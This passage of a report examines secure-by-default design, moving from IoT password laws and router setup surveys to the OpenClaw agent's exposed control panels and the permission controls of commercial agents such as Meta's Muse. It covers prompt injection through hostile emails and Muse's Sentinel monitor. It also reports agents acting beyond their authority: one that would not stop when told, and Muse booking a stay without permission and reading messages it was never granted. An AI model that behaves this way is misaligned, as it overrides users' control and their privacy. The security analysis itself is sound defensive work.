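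The regulations require the government to publish a review of their effects by the end of April 2029. In August 2026, officials were asking businesses for their views as part of an interim review, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

### Attackers still try factory passwords

Honeypots (decoy devices that record attacks) have shown for years that attackers keep their password lists up to date. NETSCOUT's *Dipping Into The Honeypot* reported in 2018 that attackers had been adding the factory logins of more devices to the ones Mirai used. Some were long and odd, such as "taZz@23495859", but once attackers know such a password, it is as easy to try as "admin". Before the British law took effect, Which? set up a fake smart home and recorded 2,435 attempts in one week to log in with weak default usernames and passwords, according to TechRadar's *Smart devices could be exposed to thousands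 of attacks per week*.

Attackers still try common usernames and passwords. Thorman (2026), in *When your IoT Device Logs in as Admin, It's too Late!*, ran a honeypot from January 18 to 25, 2026, and recorded 44,269 failed logins and 1,286 successful ones. About 39% of attempts used the username "root" in both January and February, while the share using the password "123456" rose from 15% to 27%.

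Honeypots measure what attackers try. The operator of a honeypot decides which passwords it will accept, so the successful logins do not mean that 3% of real devices are open to attack. Not all the attempts target household devices, since "root" is also the main account on many servers. Because an automated attempt takes almost no effort, attackers could keep trying factory passwords long after most devices had stopped accepting them.

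Some devices still accept default passwords. MinterEllison describes Masjesu, a botnet for hire that security researchers recently exposed, which takes over routers and cameras through unchanged default passwords and outdated software.

### Why the laws' effect is hard to measure

The laws apply to products on sale, but botnets run mostly on products that people already own. *Bot list with Telnet credentials for more than 500,000 servers* (Paganini, 2020) reported that in January 2020 someone published telnet logins for more than 515,000 servers, routers and other devices, apparently gathered by scanning for default passwords. No law on new sales would have changed those devices. *IDIoT* (2017) warned that many simple connected products would outlast their support period, and some would outlast their manufacturer.

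A rough calculation shows how slowly such a law can work. If people replace connected devices every eight years on average, at a steady rate, about a third of the devices in British homes in December 2026 would date from after the rules took effect. If about half of manufacturers had already complied, as the survey suggests, the law could have changed the passwords on only about a sixth of all devices, even with perfect compliance. The eight years is an assumption, but any plausible figure gives a small effect this soon after the rules took effect.

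Manufacturers also sell the same models in many countries. A company that redesigns its login for California will probably use the new design in Britain too. Comparing Britain with a country that has no such law would then understate the British law's effect, because both countries would have received the safer devices.

The harm also crosses borders. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of Mirai's early infections, but the attack on Dyn disrupted American services. A British law that can protect camera owners in Britain from intruders does little to protect British websites from attacks that use hacked cameras abroad.

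Attackers can also change their methods. After Mirai's author released its code in the autumn of 2016, other groups built their own versions, and the one that hit Deutsche Telekom relied on a software flaw. A later version added exploits for eight more flaws, according to Unit 42's *New Mirai Variant Adds 8 New Exploits, Targets Additional IoT Devices*. If shared passwords disappeared and attackers switched to software flaws, the number of infected devices might hardly fall. The law would still have worked in a narrower sense, because exploiting a flaw takes more skill than trying a shared password like "admin", and an update can often fix the flaw.

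Finally, each manufacturer writes its own statement that its product meets the rules, and the shop checks that the statement exists, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect* explains. Counting these statements would therefore show how many companies claim to comply, not how many devices have safe passwords.

Changes in botnet size alone can't show whether these laws worked. Mirai shrank by five-sixths in the three months after its peak, long before any of the laws existed. A better study would count infected devices in Britain and in similar countries over several years, and separate models released before April 2024 from later ones. Researchers can often spot infected devices by their scanning traffic. Identifying the exact model is harder, partly because Mirai removed the text that devices use to identify themselves. Testing whether strangers' devices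 accept a default password would be more direct, but it is a crime in many countries.

### Fixing the product instead of advising the owner

The older approach was to tell owners to change the password, which works only if they can find it. *Easier Said Than Done*, a 2023 study of this advice, found that 75% of the sources it analysed gave no information about a default password. According to the study, an owner might then change a different password, such as the one for the home Wi-Fi, and believe the device is safe. For two manufacturers, the "default password" was a parental PIN that gave no protection from attacks over the internet.

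Even an owner who changes the default password may remain exposed. Some video recorders made by Xiongmai had a second, built-in login that kept working after the owner reset the main password, according to SpyCloud's *Analyzing 515,000 Leaked Telnet Credentials*. Only the manufacturer could remove this login, through a software update.

Security advice can also stay in circulation after the problem it addresses is gone. *Am I Just Dumb?* examined advice to replace a simple, publicly known password, but none of the six devices had one, so owners who searched for it wasted their time.

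The laws avoid these problems because they regulate the product. A unique password works like a control that is on by default, since it protects an owner who never opens the manual. A forced password change works like a required choice. Neither depends on the owner finding a setting. The EU also objects to letting owners skip the password, which was the remaining way to leave a device unprotected.

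The two options do not protect people equally well, however. Britain bans guessable passwords only when the manufacturer assigns them, so an owner who has to choose a password can still choose "123456". Thorman describes a newly installed workplace security system that monitored sensitive material. Someone had changed the password for its "root" account from "password" to "admin", which would have satisfied a rule that only required a change. An AI agent that makes its user choose permissions during setup has the same weakness.

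A narrow rule has another drawback. *IDIoT* predicted that manufacturers would do no more than meet minimum standards, because customers rarely pay more for security. But a narrow rule is easy to test. An inspector can buy two cameras of the same model, set them up and check whether the password for one opens the other, whereas two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a camera is "reasonably" secure.

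## What does router setup show about steps left to the user?

A law can require a device to prompt for a new password, but the user still has to set one. Home routers show how people respond to such prompts, because their setup includes both steps that get a household online and steps that only protect it.

A router's owner can usually control four things that matter for security:

- The Wi-Fi password lets phones and laptops join the network.
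- The administrator password opens the router's settings page. An attacker who has it can, for example, redirect the household to fake websites.
- The network name appears in the list of networks on nearby phones. The factory name often reveals the provider or manufacturer.
- Updates to the firmware, the software built into the router, fix security flaws.

A phone can't join a protected network without the Wi-Fi password, but the internet works just as well if the owner never thinks about the administrator password or updates.

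### What router owners told researchers

*Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, CHI 2025) reports a survey of 392 people conducted in August and September 2023. Of these, 321 answered in Chinese and 71 in English. The researchers sent the survey to people they knew, who passed it on to others. About 42% of the participants had studied or worked in information technology, so the group probably knew more about routers than the general public.

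The 15 questions covered who had set up the router, whether the participant had set or changed each password, and how they usually approached new equipment. Two questions showed screenshots from real routers, one of a prompt for a new administrator password and the other of a firmware update offer, and asked what the participant would do.

About 61% said they mostly accept the default settings on new equipment. Among people without an IT background, 30% of the Chinese-language group and 44% of the English-language group said they didn't understand the technical terms and tended to proceed anyway. People with an IT background had less trouble with the terms, but about a third said they wanted to use the equipment quickly and would change the settings later if necessary.

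From these answers, Ye and colleagues estimated that 91% of participants' routers ran on default settings. The 91% leaves out only people who had configured a router themselves and did not keep the defaults. It includes routers set up by technicians, who Ye and colleagues assumed keep the defaults, and routers that work as soon as the owner plugs them in.

The paper's counts give a lower figure: between 80% and 84% of the 371 participants with an internet plan were using default settings. Of the 114 participants who had configured a router of their own, 59 did not say they mostly accept defaults. Another 14 had configured a router from their internet provider, and the exact percentage depends on how many of them kept the defaults.

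People changed more than even this range suggests. Of the 229 participants who had relied on a technician or simply plugged the router in, 147 (64%) said they had changed the Wi-Fi password. The estimate therefore describes people who accepted most of the setup they were given, but not necessarily all of it.

People who configured the router themselves changed passwords even more often. Of these 128 participants, 120 had set or changed the Wi-Fi password and 107 the administrator password. When a technician had set up a provider's router, only 54 of 140 participants had changed the administrator password.

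### The Broadband Genie surveys

Surveys by Broadband Genie, a British website that compares internet deals, suggest that most people keep their router's default passwords. Stahie (2025) reported in *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* that in the site's October 2025 survey of 3,242 UK users, 47% had never changed any default setting, 81% had kept the administrator password, 69% had kept the Wi-Fi password and 85% had kept the network name.

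Earlier surveys had similar results, according to ISPreview's *Survey Warns Many UK Broadband Routers Open to Security Threats* (2018), Vumetric's *Many users don’t know how to protect their broadband Wi-Fi routers* (2022) and ISPreview's *Survey Claims UK Internet Users Leave Broadband Routers Open to Hackers* (2024).

| Survey | UK users | Kept administrator password | Kept Wi-Fi password | Never updated firmware | Changed no setting |
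|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,205 | 82% | not reported | 86% | 52% |
| 2022 | 1,320 | 84% | not reported | 88% | 48% |
| 2024 | 3,045 | 86% | 72% | 89% | 52% |
| 2025 | 3,242 | 81% | 69% | 84% | 47% |

ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) reports that 73% of people who left their router settings alone did so mainly because they saw no reason to change them, while 22% didn't know how. Worry about hackers doesn't necessarily lead to action. In an older Broadband Genie survey of 2,000 users, 54% were concerned that someone might hack their router, but only 19% had ever opened its administration controls, according to *Oh Britain. Worried your routers will be hacked*.

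Broadband Genie gains publicity from alarming results, and McAfee, which sells security software, supported the 2025 survey. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and they have changed little in seven years. But ISPreview advised readers to take them with "a sizeable pinch of salt", because most British households get a router from their provider, usually with a randomly generated password. Keeping that password may be safe.

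The research site Comparitech tested 9,927 routers of 12 popular models over the internet and found that 635 of them, or 6.4%, accepted a publicly known default password, according to RWS Magazine's *Comparitech one out of 16 home Wi-Fi routers vulnerable to password attack*. That figure is far below 81%, but it isn't the share of all routers at risk, because the scan could test only routers that answered from outside the home.

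### Why the two sources disagree about passwords

Part of the gap probably comes from the wording. Ye and colleagues asked whether people had ever "set up or change[d]" a password. Someone who only entered a password during setup could answer yes, but also tell Broadband Genie that they had never changed it.

The choice of participants also affects the results. In 2017 the broadband news site ISPreview surveyed 1,384 of its readers, and 76% said they had changed the administrator password and 74% the Wi-Fi password (ISPreview, 2017). These readers lived in the same country as Broadband Genie's respondents, but their answers were much closer to those in the CHI study. People who read broadband news, like people who know computer scientists, are probably unusually willing to open a settings page.

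Countries also differ in how people get their routers. In the Chinese-language group, 53% of participants with an internet plan used their own router, whereas British households mostly use one from their provider. Routers from a shop are more likely to need setup, which may include a password prompt, than those from a provider, which often arrive ready to use.

Some routers force the owner to set new passwords during setup. For *Exposed by Default*, Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025) bought 40 routers from 14 brands and set them up as they thought an average user would. Twenty-eight routers required the owner to complete the setup screens, but only ten of those required both a new Wi-Fi password and a new administrator password. The other 18 didn't force a change to the passwords. Forced changes can therefore explain some of the high figures in the CHI study, but probably not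 all.

No one has measured how much each of these differences contributes. Asking the same random sample both versions of the question would at least isolate the effect of the wording. Until then, Broadband Genie's figures are probably more representative of ordinary British households, and the CHI figures of people who set up a router themselves.

### When the router insists on a password

People who have to choose a password often look for the easiest one the router will accept. Ye and colleagues showed participants a setup screen with a password-strength meter and offered six ways to respond. In the Chinese-language group, 30% to 40% of each age group would pick a simple pattern that the meter rates as "very strong", such as "!Aa12345". About half of those under 40 would use personal information, such as a name or birthday. The English-language group was more careful, and 39% chose a random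 password that earned the top rating.

In *Exposed by Default*, only 17.6% of respondents across both groups said they would choose a random password of any kind. They were answering about an imagined setup, and people in a hurry to get online may be less careful than they expect.

Eight of the 40 routers had no strength requirement for the administrator password. All ten that required new passwords accepted a Wi-Fi password of eight digits, so a manufacturer could truthfully report that every owner had completed the password step even if many had typed "12345678".

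Setup software can choose the password for the user. Ho, Dearman and Truong (2010), in *Improving Users’ Security Choices on Home Wireless Networks*, built setup screens that generated a random 63-character Wi-Fi password and passed it to the household's devices, so nobody had to invent or type it. People who used these screens got stronger protection than people who used a leading manufacturer's version.

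### What manufacturers and providers did without the owner's help

Wi-Fi encryption scrambles traffic so that people nearby can't read it. Early routers supported it, but it was usually off by default. In 2004, a man drove 800 miles around California and recorded the networks he passed. Only a third used basic encryption, and nearly 40% still had all their factory settings. "They took it out of the box, powered it up, and it worked," he told the Associated Press in *WIRELESS Networks need more security*.

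In *Predictors of Home-Based Wireless Security*, Hottell, Carter and Deniszczuk (2006) recorded 2,443 home routers in a small American college town. One brand, 2Wire, supplied setup software that took the owner through encryption while installing the router, and 97% of the 2Wire routers they identified used encryption. Some Linksys models turned encryption on when the owner pressed two buttons, and 88% of those used it. Among all other routers, 55% used encryption. Encryption was no more common in neighbourhoods with more education or higher incomes.

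The researchers could not assign routers to households at random, so buyers of different brands may have differed in unmeasured ways. But Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in Toronto a few years later. About 99% of 2Wire routers there used encryption, compared with roughly 75% of those from Linksys, D-Link, Netgear and Belkin.

Providers then began supplying routers with encryption turned on and a password printed on a label. Schreuders and Bhat recorded Wi-Fi networks across Leeds, in northern England, in late 2012 for *Not All ISPs Equally Secure Home Users*. Of the 5,158 networks with a British provider's standard name, only 12 had no encryption. Of the other 2,689, which included networks people had configured themselves, 120 had none.

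A factory setting can also leave people with protection that no longer works. In Leeds, 271 of the provider-named networks still used WEP, an early encryption method that researchers had broken more than a decade before. BT's oldest routers all used it, while its newer ones used a much stronger method. Few customers were likely to notice the difference, since both kinds of network required a password and provided a working connection.

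### Passwords that were unique but predictable

A unique password on each router's label protects people only if nobody can work it out. Schreuders and Bhat describe an older Netgear router that the provider Sky gave its customers. Each router had its own Wi-Fi password, but an attacker in range could deduce it from the MAC address, a hardware identifier that the router broadcasts.

Other routers had problems similar to Sky's. Speakers at a 2016 security conference had worked out the formula for the passwords printed on a widely used modem's labels and rewritten it in about 100 lines of code, according to HITB's *In Stickers We Trust* (2016). Novella Lorente, Meijer and Verdult (2015), in *Scrutinizing WPA2 Password Generating Algorithms in Wireless Routers*, found weaknesses in routers used by companies in several countries and concluded that the problem seemed to affect the whole industry.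 Britain's password rules now restrict passwords derived from device identifiers.

Even a random password can be too short. An attacker who records a device joining a network can test guesses on another computer, where the router can't detect them. *False Sense of Security on Protected Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) lists a TP-Link model with a label password of eight digits, which allows 100 million combinations. The eight-letter passwords on Sky's and Virgin Media's routers in the Leeds study allowed about 209 billion, and BT's passwords of ten letters and digits allowed about four million times as many. The customer does the same amount of work whatever the length, so the manufacturer has little reason to choose a short password.

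Manufacturers and providers were slower to fix the administrator password. *Owning Your Home Network* (2015) examined ten routers on sale in Germany in 2013 and found that each manufacturer seemed to use the same default login on all its units. One router had no login. In Leeds, Sky's administrator password was "sky" and Virgin Media's was "changeme".

### Updates without a prompt

Firmware updates show the same difference between asking the owner and updating automatically. Among people in the CHI study who didn't update their router or didn't know how, 41% of the Chinese-language group and 23% of the English-language group would press Cancel when setup offered an update. Unless the router updates itself, some of these people will keep the factory software for as long as they own the router.

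Automatic updates reach users who don't update their routers themselves. When Which? found a flaw in the British provider EE's Smart Hub router, EE sent a fix to customers' routers without asking them to do anything. So the 84% of Broadband Genie's respondents who had "never updated" their router may include many whose provider had updated it for them.

Automatic updates also need protection. In *Exposed by Default*, seven of the 40 routers downloaded update files over an unencrypted connection, which could let an attacker tamper with them. Updates also stop when the manufacturer or provider drops support for a model. Which?'s *Millions of people in the UK at risk of using unsecure routers* (2021) advised customers with an old router to consider changing provider if their current one refused to replace it, so the customer again has to act.

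### What this means for the order of an agent's setup screens

People tend to complete the steps that get them online and skip those that only protect them. In both sets of surveys, they changed the Wi-Fi password, which every new phone needs, more often than the administrator password. Manufacturers encourage the same priorities. *Easier Said Than Done*, the study of security advice for device owners, found that the help pages it examined mostly aimed to help users connect a device rather than secure the network.

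Where the password step comes in setup may also explain much of the disagreement about Wi-Fi passwords. On a router that asks for a password during setup, choosing one is part of getting online, and nearly everyone does it. If the router comes with a working password on its label, changing it only adds protection, and most people leave it alone.

Connecting the mailbox to an email agent is the equivalent of getting online with a new router. Once the agent can answer a question about their mail, users have what they wanted, and many will probably skip a screen headed "Finish securing your agent". Promising to ask again later may not help much, since even people with an IT background often put off changing settings.

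The protections should therefore already be active when the mailbox connects. If the company needs an answer that only the user can give, such as which of two mailboxes the agent may read, it should ask before the connection screen or on it. It should preselect the more cautious answer for users who hurry through.

A company that asks ten security questions before the mailbox connects may lose some users and teach the rest to click through without reading. According to a figure cited by Ho and colleagues, buyers returned nearly a quarter of the wireless access points sold in 2006 because they couldn't get them to work with their home network. One or two questions, with everything else already set, would fit the router evidence better, though companies would still need to test that on agents.

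## What happened when a popular open-source agent left protections to its users?

Router owners often skip steps whose only purpose is protection. OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in January 2026, left similar steps to its users. The stakes were higher because an attacker who takes over an agent can use every account connected to it.

OpenClaw is free software that runs on the user's computer or a rented server. People give it tasks through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands on the computer, and it can also browse the web, shop, read and write files and send email, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on January 27, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later.

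Steinberger called it a hobby project and warned that "most non-techies should not install this." Many people installed it anyway. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, describes people buying Mac minis for it or renting cheap cloud servers, often on the advice of online influencers. The installer showed a security warning, but Cruz thinks most users clicked through without understanding what they were configuring, though he did not measure how many skipped it.

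### Was the control panel open by default?

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, provides a control panel, a web page for chatting with the agent and changing its settings. Only programs on the same machine can connect if the gateway listens only on the "loopback" address, but if it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections from every network the machine is on. A home router usually blocks strangers from reaching the panel, but a rented server often has a public address, which can let them in.

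Security companies disagreed about OpenClaw's default network setting. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* said that OpenClaw listened on 0.0.0.0 "out of the box", but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* said that it listened locally.

Censys was right about ordinary installations from at least late January. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, and its *Changelog* (2026) entry for 2026.1.21 says the developers decided to "keep" the automatic setting "loopback-first". *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) checked the code of version 2026.2.6-3 and found that the gateway used loopback unless the user chose otherwise. The analysis defends the project on nearly every point, but it cites the exact line of code. GitLab's security advisory for versions up to 2026.2.9 and the current documentation also give loopback as the default.

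SecurityScorecard's description fits containers, which run a program apart from the rest of the machine. In February, OpenClaw's configuration file for Docker, a container system, made the gateway listen on all addresses. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway still does so when it detects a container, because traffic has to reach it from outside. The panel is exposed to the internet only if the host machine also passes outside traffic to the container.

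There is less evidence for versions from before mid-January. The word "keep" suggests that the local default already existed, but SecurityScorecard's description may fit some of those versions better.

Some guides added to the confusion. Remote OpenClaw, a third-party site, calls 0.0.0.0 the default and advises readers not to change it. The hosting company E2B tells customers to make the gateway listen on 0.0.0.0, which its service requires, but also to set a login token, a long secret that works like a password (E2B's *openclaw gateway*).

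### How users opened the panel

Many users wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, which the local default prevented. During setup, they could make the gateway accept connections from beyond the local machine. The panel then would not work over an unencrypted connection, but the error message included the name of the setting that turned off this check. Cruz found that changing this setting was one of the two most common ways around the restriction.

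The other was to put a second web server in front of the gateway to pass on requests from the internet. Because those requests reached the gateway from the same machine, the gateway could treat a stranger as the local user and skip the login. The developers tightened this check in version 2026.1.24-3.

In both cases the default was safe, but people changed it when it stopped them from doing what they had installed the agent to do. A simple, safe way to connect from a phone might have kept more panels private than another warning.

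Before version 2026.1.29, a malicious web page could use the owner's browser to steal the login token and take control of the agent, even if the agent accepted connections only from the owner's computer, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

### Which protections were on

| Protection | Before January 29, 2026 | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
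| Login to the control panel | Users could turn it off | Required for outside connections, but a one-letter password was enough | Required by default; setup creates a token |
| Network access | Local by default, at least from late January | Local, except in containers | Local, except in containers |
| Isolation from the computer | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Limits on commands | From January 20, an approved list by default | Approval by default, according to the code analysis | By May, no approval prompts by default |
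| Checks on add-ons | Little or none | A code scanner from version 2026.2.6 | From a late-March test version, serious findings block installation |

OpenClaw's developers made it harder for strangers to reach the agent, but they also let it do more without asking. In January, they limited the agent by default to an approved list of commands. By May, the documentation said that commands on the user's machine would run without approval prompts unless the user tightened the settings. It called this default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

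The documentation's reasoning is that a single trusted person operates the agent. A login keeps strangers out, but it doesn't stop a hostile instruction hidden in an email that the owner asks the agent to read. In that case, an approval prompt or a permission limit might be the only thing that prevents harm. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents with access to the messaging tool can also send messages across conversations and chat services by default.

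OpenClaw offers stricter settings, but users have to find them in the documentation and copy them into their configuration. This "hardened baseline in 60 seconds" keeps the gateway local, refuses commands and disables the agent's file tools. Security agencies have asked manufacturers to replace this kind of "hardening guide" with "loosening guides".

Add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, had even weaker protection at first. The project's marketplace let anyone with a week-old GitHub account publish one without a code review or malware scan, according to HackerNoobTips' *Is OpenClaw Really a Dumpster Fire*. Attackers published malicious skills there in late January, just as thousands of new users arrived. Scanning began in early February. From test version 2026.3.31-beta.1, OpenClaw (2026) blocks an installation by default if the scan fails or finds seriously dangerous code. A user can still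 force the installation with an option that has "dangerously" in its name.

OpenClaw's developers even removed the stop button from the chat page in version 2026.1.21, then showed one again during active runs in 2026.1.24, according to the changelog. The button matters because a researcher's OpenClaw agent would not stop when told to.

### What the scans counted

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations range from under 2,000 to over 250,000. AI CERTs attributes a count of 1,842 to the security company Penligent. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) describes a public "watchboard" with 250,586 entries. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a later search that CyberDesserts ran on Censys data and also reports SecurityScorecard's highest figure.

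| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Penligent, via AI CERTs | A sample of installations | 1,842 |
| January 31 | Censys | Control panels with one of the two older names in the page title | 21,639 |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Different installations seen in daily scans of the usual port | Over 30,000 |
| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | Matches for the panel's icon | 40,214 |
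| February | SecurityScorecard, via CyberDesserts | Installations identified from their responses | 135,000 |
| March 31 | Censys data, via CyberDesserts | Live installations on four ports | 63,070 |
| Undated | Watchboard, via AI Insight Log | Entries in a public list | 250,586 |

Timing explains some of the differences. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Cruz's figure is also cumulative, so it includes installations that were online for only a day, whereas the Censys figure for January 31 covers only that day.

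The scans also looked for different things. Censys searched for page titles containing "Moltbot" or "Clawdbot", so it missed panels that already used the name OpenClaw. Cruz checked only port 18789, the gateway's usual network port, so he missed gateways set to a different port.

Finally, several installations can share one internet address. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The figures on SecurityScorecard's own page, which the company updated after publication, are hard to reconcile. The page reports more than 40,000 icon matches but only 4,574 addresses after removing duplicates and identifying each network's operator, and the operators' shares of those addresses add up to more than 150%. SecurityScorecard's counts support no estimate more exact than "tens of thousands".

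### Reachable panels and unprotected ones

A scan that finds a control panel usually reaches only its front page. Censys reported that most of the panels it saw still required a token. The watchboard lists each entry's login status, so its 250,586 entries can't all be unprotected.

A login page doesn't make a panel safe if it accepts weak passwords, though. When Cruz tested his own installation in early 2026, it accepted "a" as a password. Routers that force the owner to choose a Wi-Fi password but accept "12345678" have the same weakness. OpenClaw now creates a token during setup and rejects blank tokens and the example tokens printed in its documentation.

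Two widely repeated percentages make the situation look worse than the evidence supports. The first, from a 2026 audit by the security researcher Maor Dayan, is that 93% of exposed installations had a critical flaw that let attackers bypass the login. A common retelling turns this into 39,060 of 42,000 installations. But 39,060 is exactly 93% of 42,000, and the other counts in the same list are also exact percentages of that round number, so someone probably multiplied the percentages by the total instead of counting. It's unclear from the retelling how many panels Dayan tested for the flaw, so the 93% may apply to a much smaller group. The figure also fits poorly with Censys's finding that most panels required a token, although a panel with a flawed login could still require one.

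The other figure, 63%, is the share of installations that SecurityScorecard reported as "vulnerable", but people online have repeated it as the share with no login at all. An installation can require a strong token and still be vulnerable because its software is out of date.

SecurityScorecard's figures on old versions are more useful. Of 23,505 panels with a readable title, 78% still had one of the project's two earlier names, so they were running versions from before the January 29 changes. Cruz also saw the number of Moltbot installations grow after the project became OpenClaw. Users of these older versions did not get the new defaults until they updated.

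### What the project changed

The most important changes came in version 2026.1.29. The developers removed the option to run the gateway without a login and the "off" choice in setup. The gateway now will not start if it would accept connections from other machines without a login. The current documentation again includes a mode with no login for private networks, but users have to choose it explicitly.

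OpenClaw also has a command, "openclaw security audit", that checks an installation for risky settings and can fix some of them. It existed in mid-January, before most of the exposed installations appeared. The developers have since added checks, including a critical warning for a control panel without a login and a warning for tokens shorter than 24 characters. But the audit helps only people who run it, while the refusal to start also applies to users who have never heard of the audit.

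The developers also removed one reason for turning protections off. The panel's check on the user's device now works over unencrypted connections, so users no longer get the error that led many to disable the check. One setting that used to bypass it now has no effect.

### Official warnings and later exposure

Belgium's national cybersecurity centre warned about OpenClaw's security flaws, according to Techzine. Microsoft wrote that "for most environments, the appropriate decision may be not to deploy it", as quoted in Bhardwaj's *220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed. Here's How to Check Yours*. On March 11, Chinese authorities barred state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, CyberDesserts reports, while some local governments were subsidising companies that built on it.

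Exposure was probably higher at the end of March than at the end of January, and it may or may not have peaked in February. Censys's figures nearly tripled between January 31 and March 31, although the search terms changed in between. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in the six weeks to March 31, from 135,000 to 63,070, and credits the warnings and safer configurations. But the first number comes from SecurityScorecard and the second from Censys, and the two companies identify installations differently.

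Even a real fall would be hard to interpret, because someone who closes the port disappears from the scans while the agent keeps its access to their files and email. About half of the installations found on March 31 were on the Chinese cloud services Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and CyberDesserts suggests that many of their operators had not seen the security advice, most of which was in English.

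## Which controls do commercial consumer agents switch on by themselves?

OpenClaw left users to find and switch on many of its protections. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google switch on more protections by default in their own agents. These agents generally ask before sending a message or making a purchase, even if the user has never opened the settings. The companies are less cautious about what an agent may read, and many of their protections work only if the user reads the approval prompts carefully.

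Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. People message it in an app, on the web or through WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel and fill in forms, according to Meta's launch statement (2026). ChatGPT can read from and act in accounts the user connects, such as a mailbox. Anthropic's Claude chatbot works similarly, while Claude Cowork is a desktop agent that handles files on the user's computer. In Google's Chrome browser, Gemini can click and type on websites, including sites where the user is already logged in.

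Much of the independent evidence on ChatGPT and Claude comes from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026). The two University of Washington researchers tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

The table shows what a new user gets without changing any settings. Companies revise these products often, so each column has a date. Google's description is a year old. "Not documented" means that the default does not appear in the company statements or tests discussed here, though a control may still exist.

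| | Muse | ChatGPT connected apps | Claude | Claude Cowork | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September to November 2026 | August 2026 | May to July 2026 | May to July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Reading | Services the user connects, plus notifications on Android phones | No prompt if OpenAI rates the action low-risk | Not documented | Folders the user grants | Sites relevant to the task; asks before some banking and medical sites |
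| Sending | Asks first | May ask or refuse | Asks, but sometimes creates drafts without asking | Not documented | Tries to ask first |
| Deleting | Not documented | May ask or refuse | Not documented | Asks for permission in a new session | Not documented |
| Spending | Asks first; uses one-time card numbers | May ask or refuse | Not documented | Not documented | Tries to ask first |
| Isolation | Virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Not documented | Container on Anthropic's servers | Virtual machine for the code it runs | Limits on which sites it can use |
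| Logs | Past and planned actions | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Each step of a task |
| Stopping | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Pause or stop at any time |
| What the user can loosen | Access to each service; prompts for lower-risk tasks | All prompts, for some apps and accounts | Each permission, to "Always allow" | Access to folders, including deletion | Not documented |
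| What the user cannot loosen | Not documented | OpenAI's safety checks | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

The companies describe their controls on sending and spending more fully than their controls on deletion. A user can cancel some purchases but may have no way to recover a deleted file.

### How Muse's Sentinel works

Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a separate one for each user. Meta's engineers assumed that a hostile email or web page would sometimes take control of the agent, and tried to limit what it could then do, as Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains. The main barrier is Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine but outside the closed-off container where Muse works. An action passes through it in these steps:

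1. Muse proposes an action that would reach the internet, such as sending an email.
2. Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers the action.
3. If one does, the action goes ahead. If none does, Sentinel asks the user. It can also block the action outright.
4. If the action needs a password or a payment card, the system supplies it from secure storage without showing it to Muse.

The second and third steps come from SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

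Because Sentinel is separate from Muse, Muse can't approve its own requests. If a hidden instruction in an email causes Muse to try to forward a bank statement, the message goes out only if Sentinel approves it. Muse also can't gain control of Sentinel by taking over its own container. According to Sheasha, even full administrator rights inside the container give Muse only an ordinary user's rights on the rest of the virtual machine. Other models outside the container check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for signs of an attack.

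Sentinel is active from the first action without any setup by the user, but it can only be as strict as the permissions it enforces. Axios reported that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Permission to email one hotel about one booking leaves little room for harm, but permission to handle all travel email could cover a message the user would never have approved. Meta's executives told Axios that too many prompts lead people to approve them by reflex, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised.

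Meta also calls Sentinel an "agent", which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions. If so, it could misjudge a request, even if Muse can't override it. A fixed rule, such as "never send to a new address without asking", would be more predictable but would interrupt the user more often.

Meta expects some attacks to succeed. It offers researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, and Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

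### What Muse did in its first months

*‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November Reuters report on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described problems with Muse. The agent had passed 10 million downloads by then. One employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never given it access to.

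A colleague found the likely reason for the Signal message. On Android phones, Muse had permission by default to read push notifications, which often contain the text of new messages. Reuters repeated the test with Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone, and through screenshots and accessibility tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

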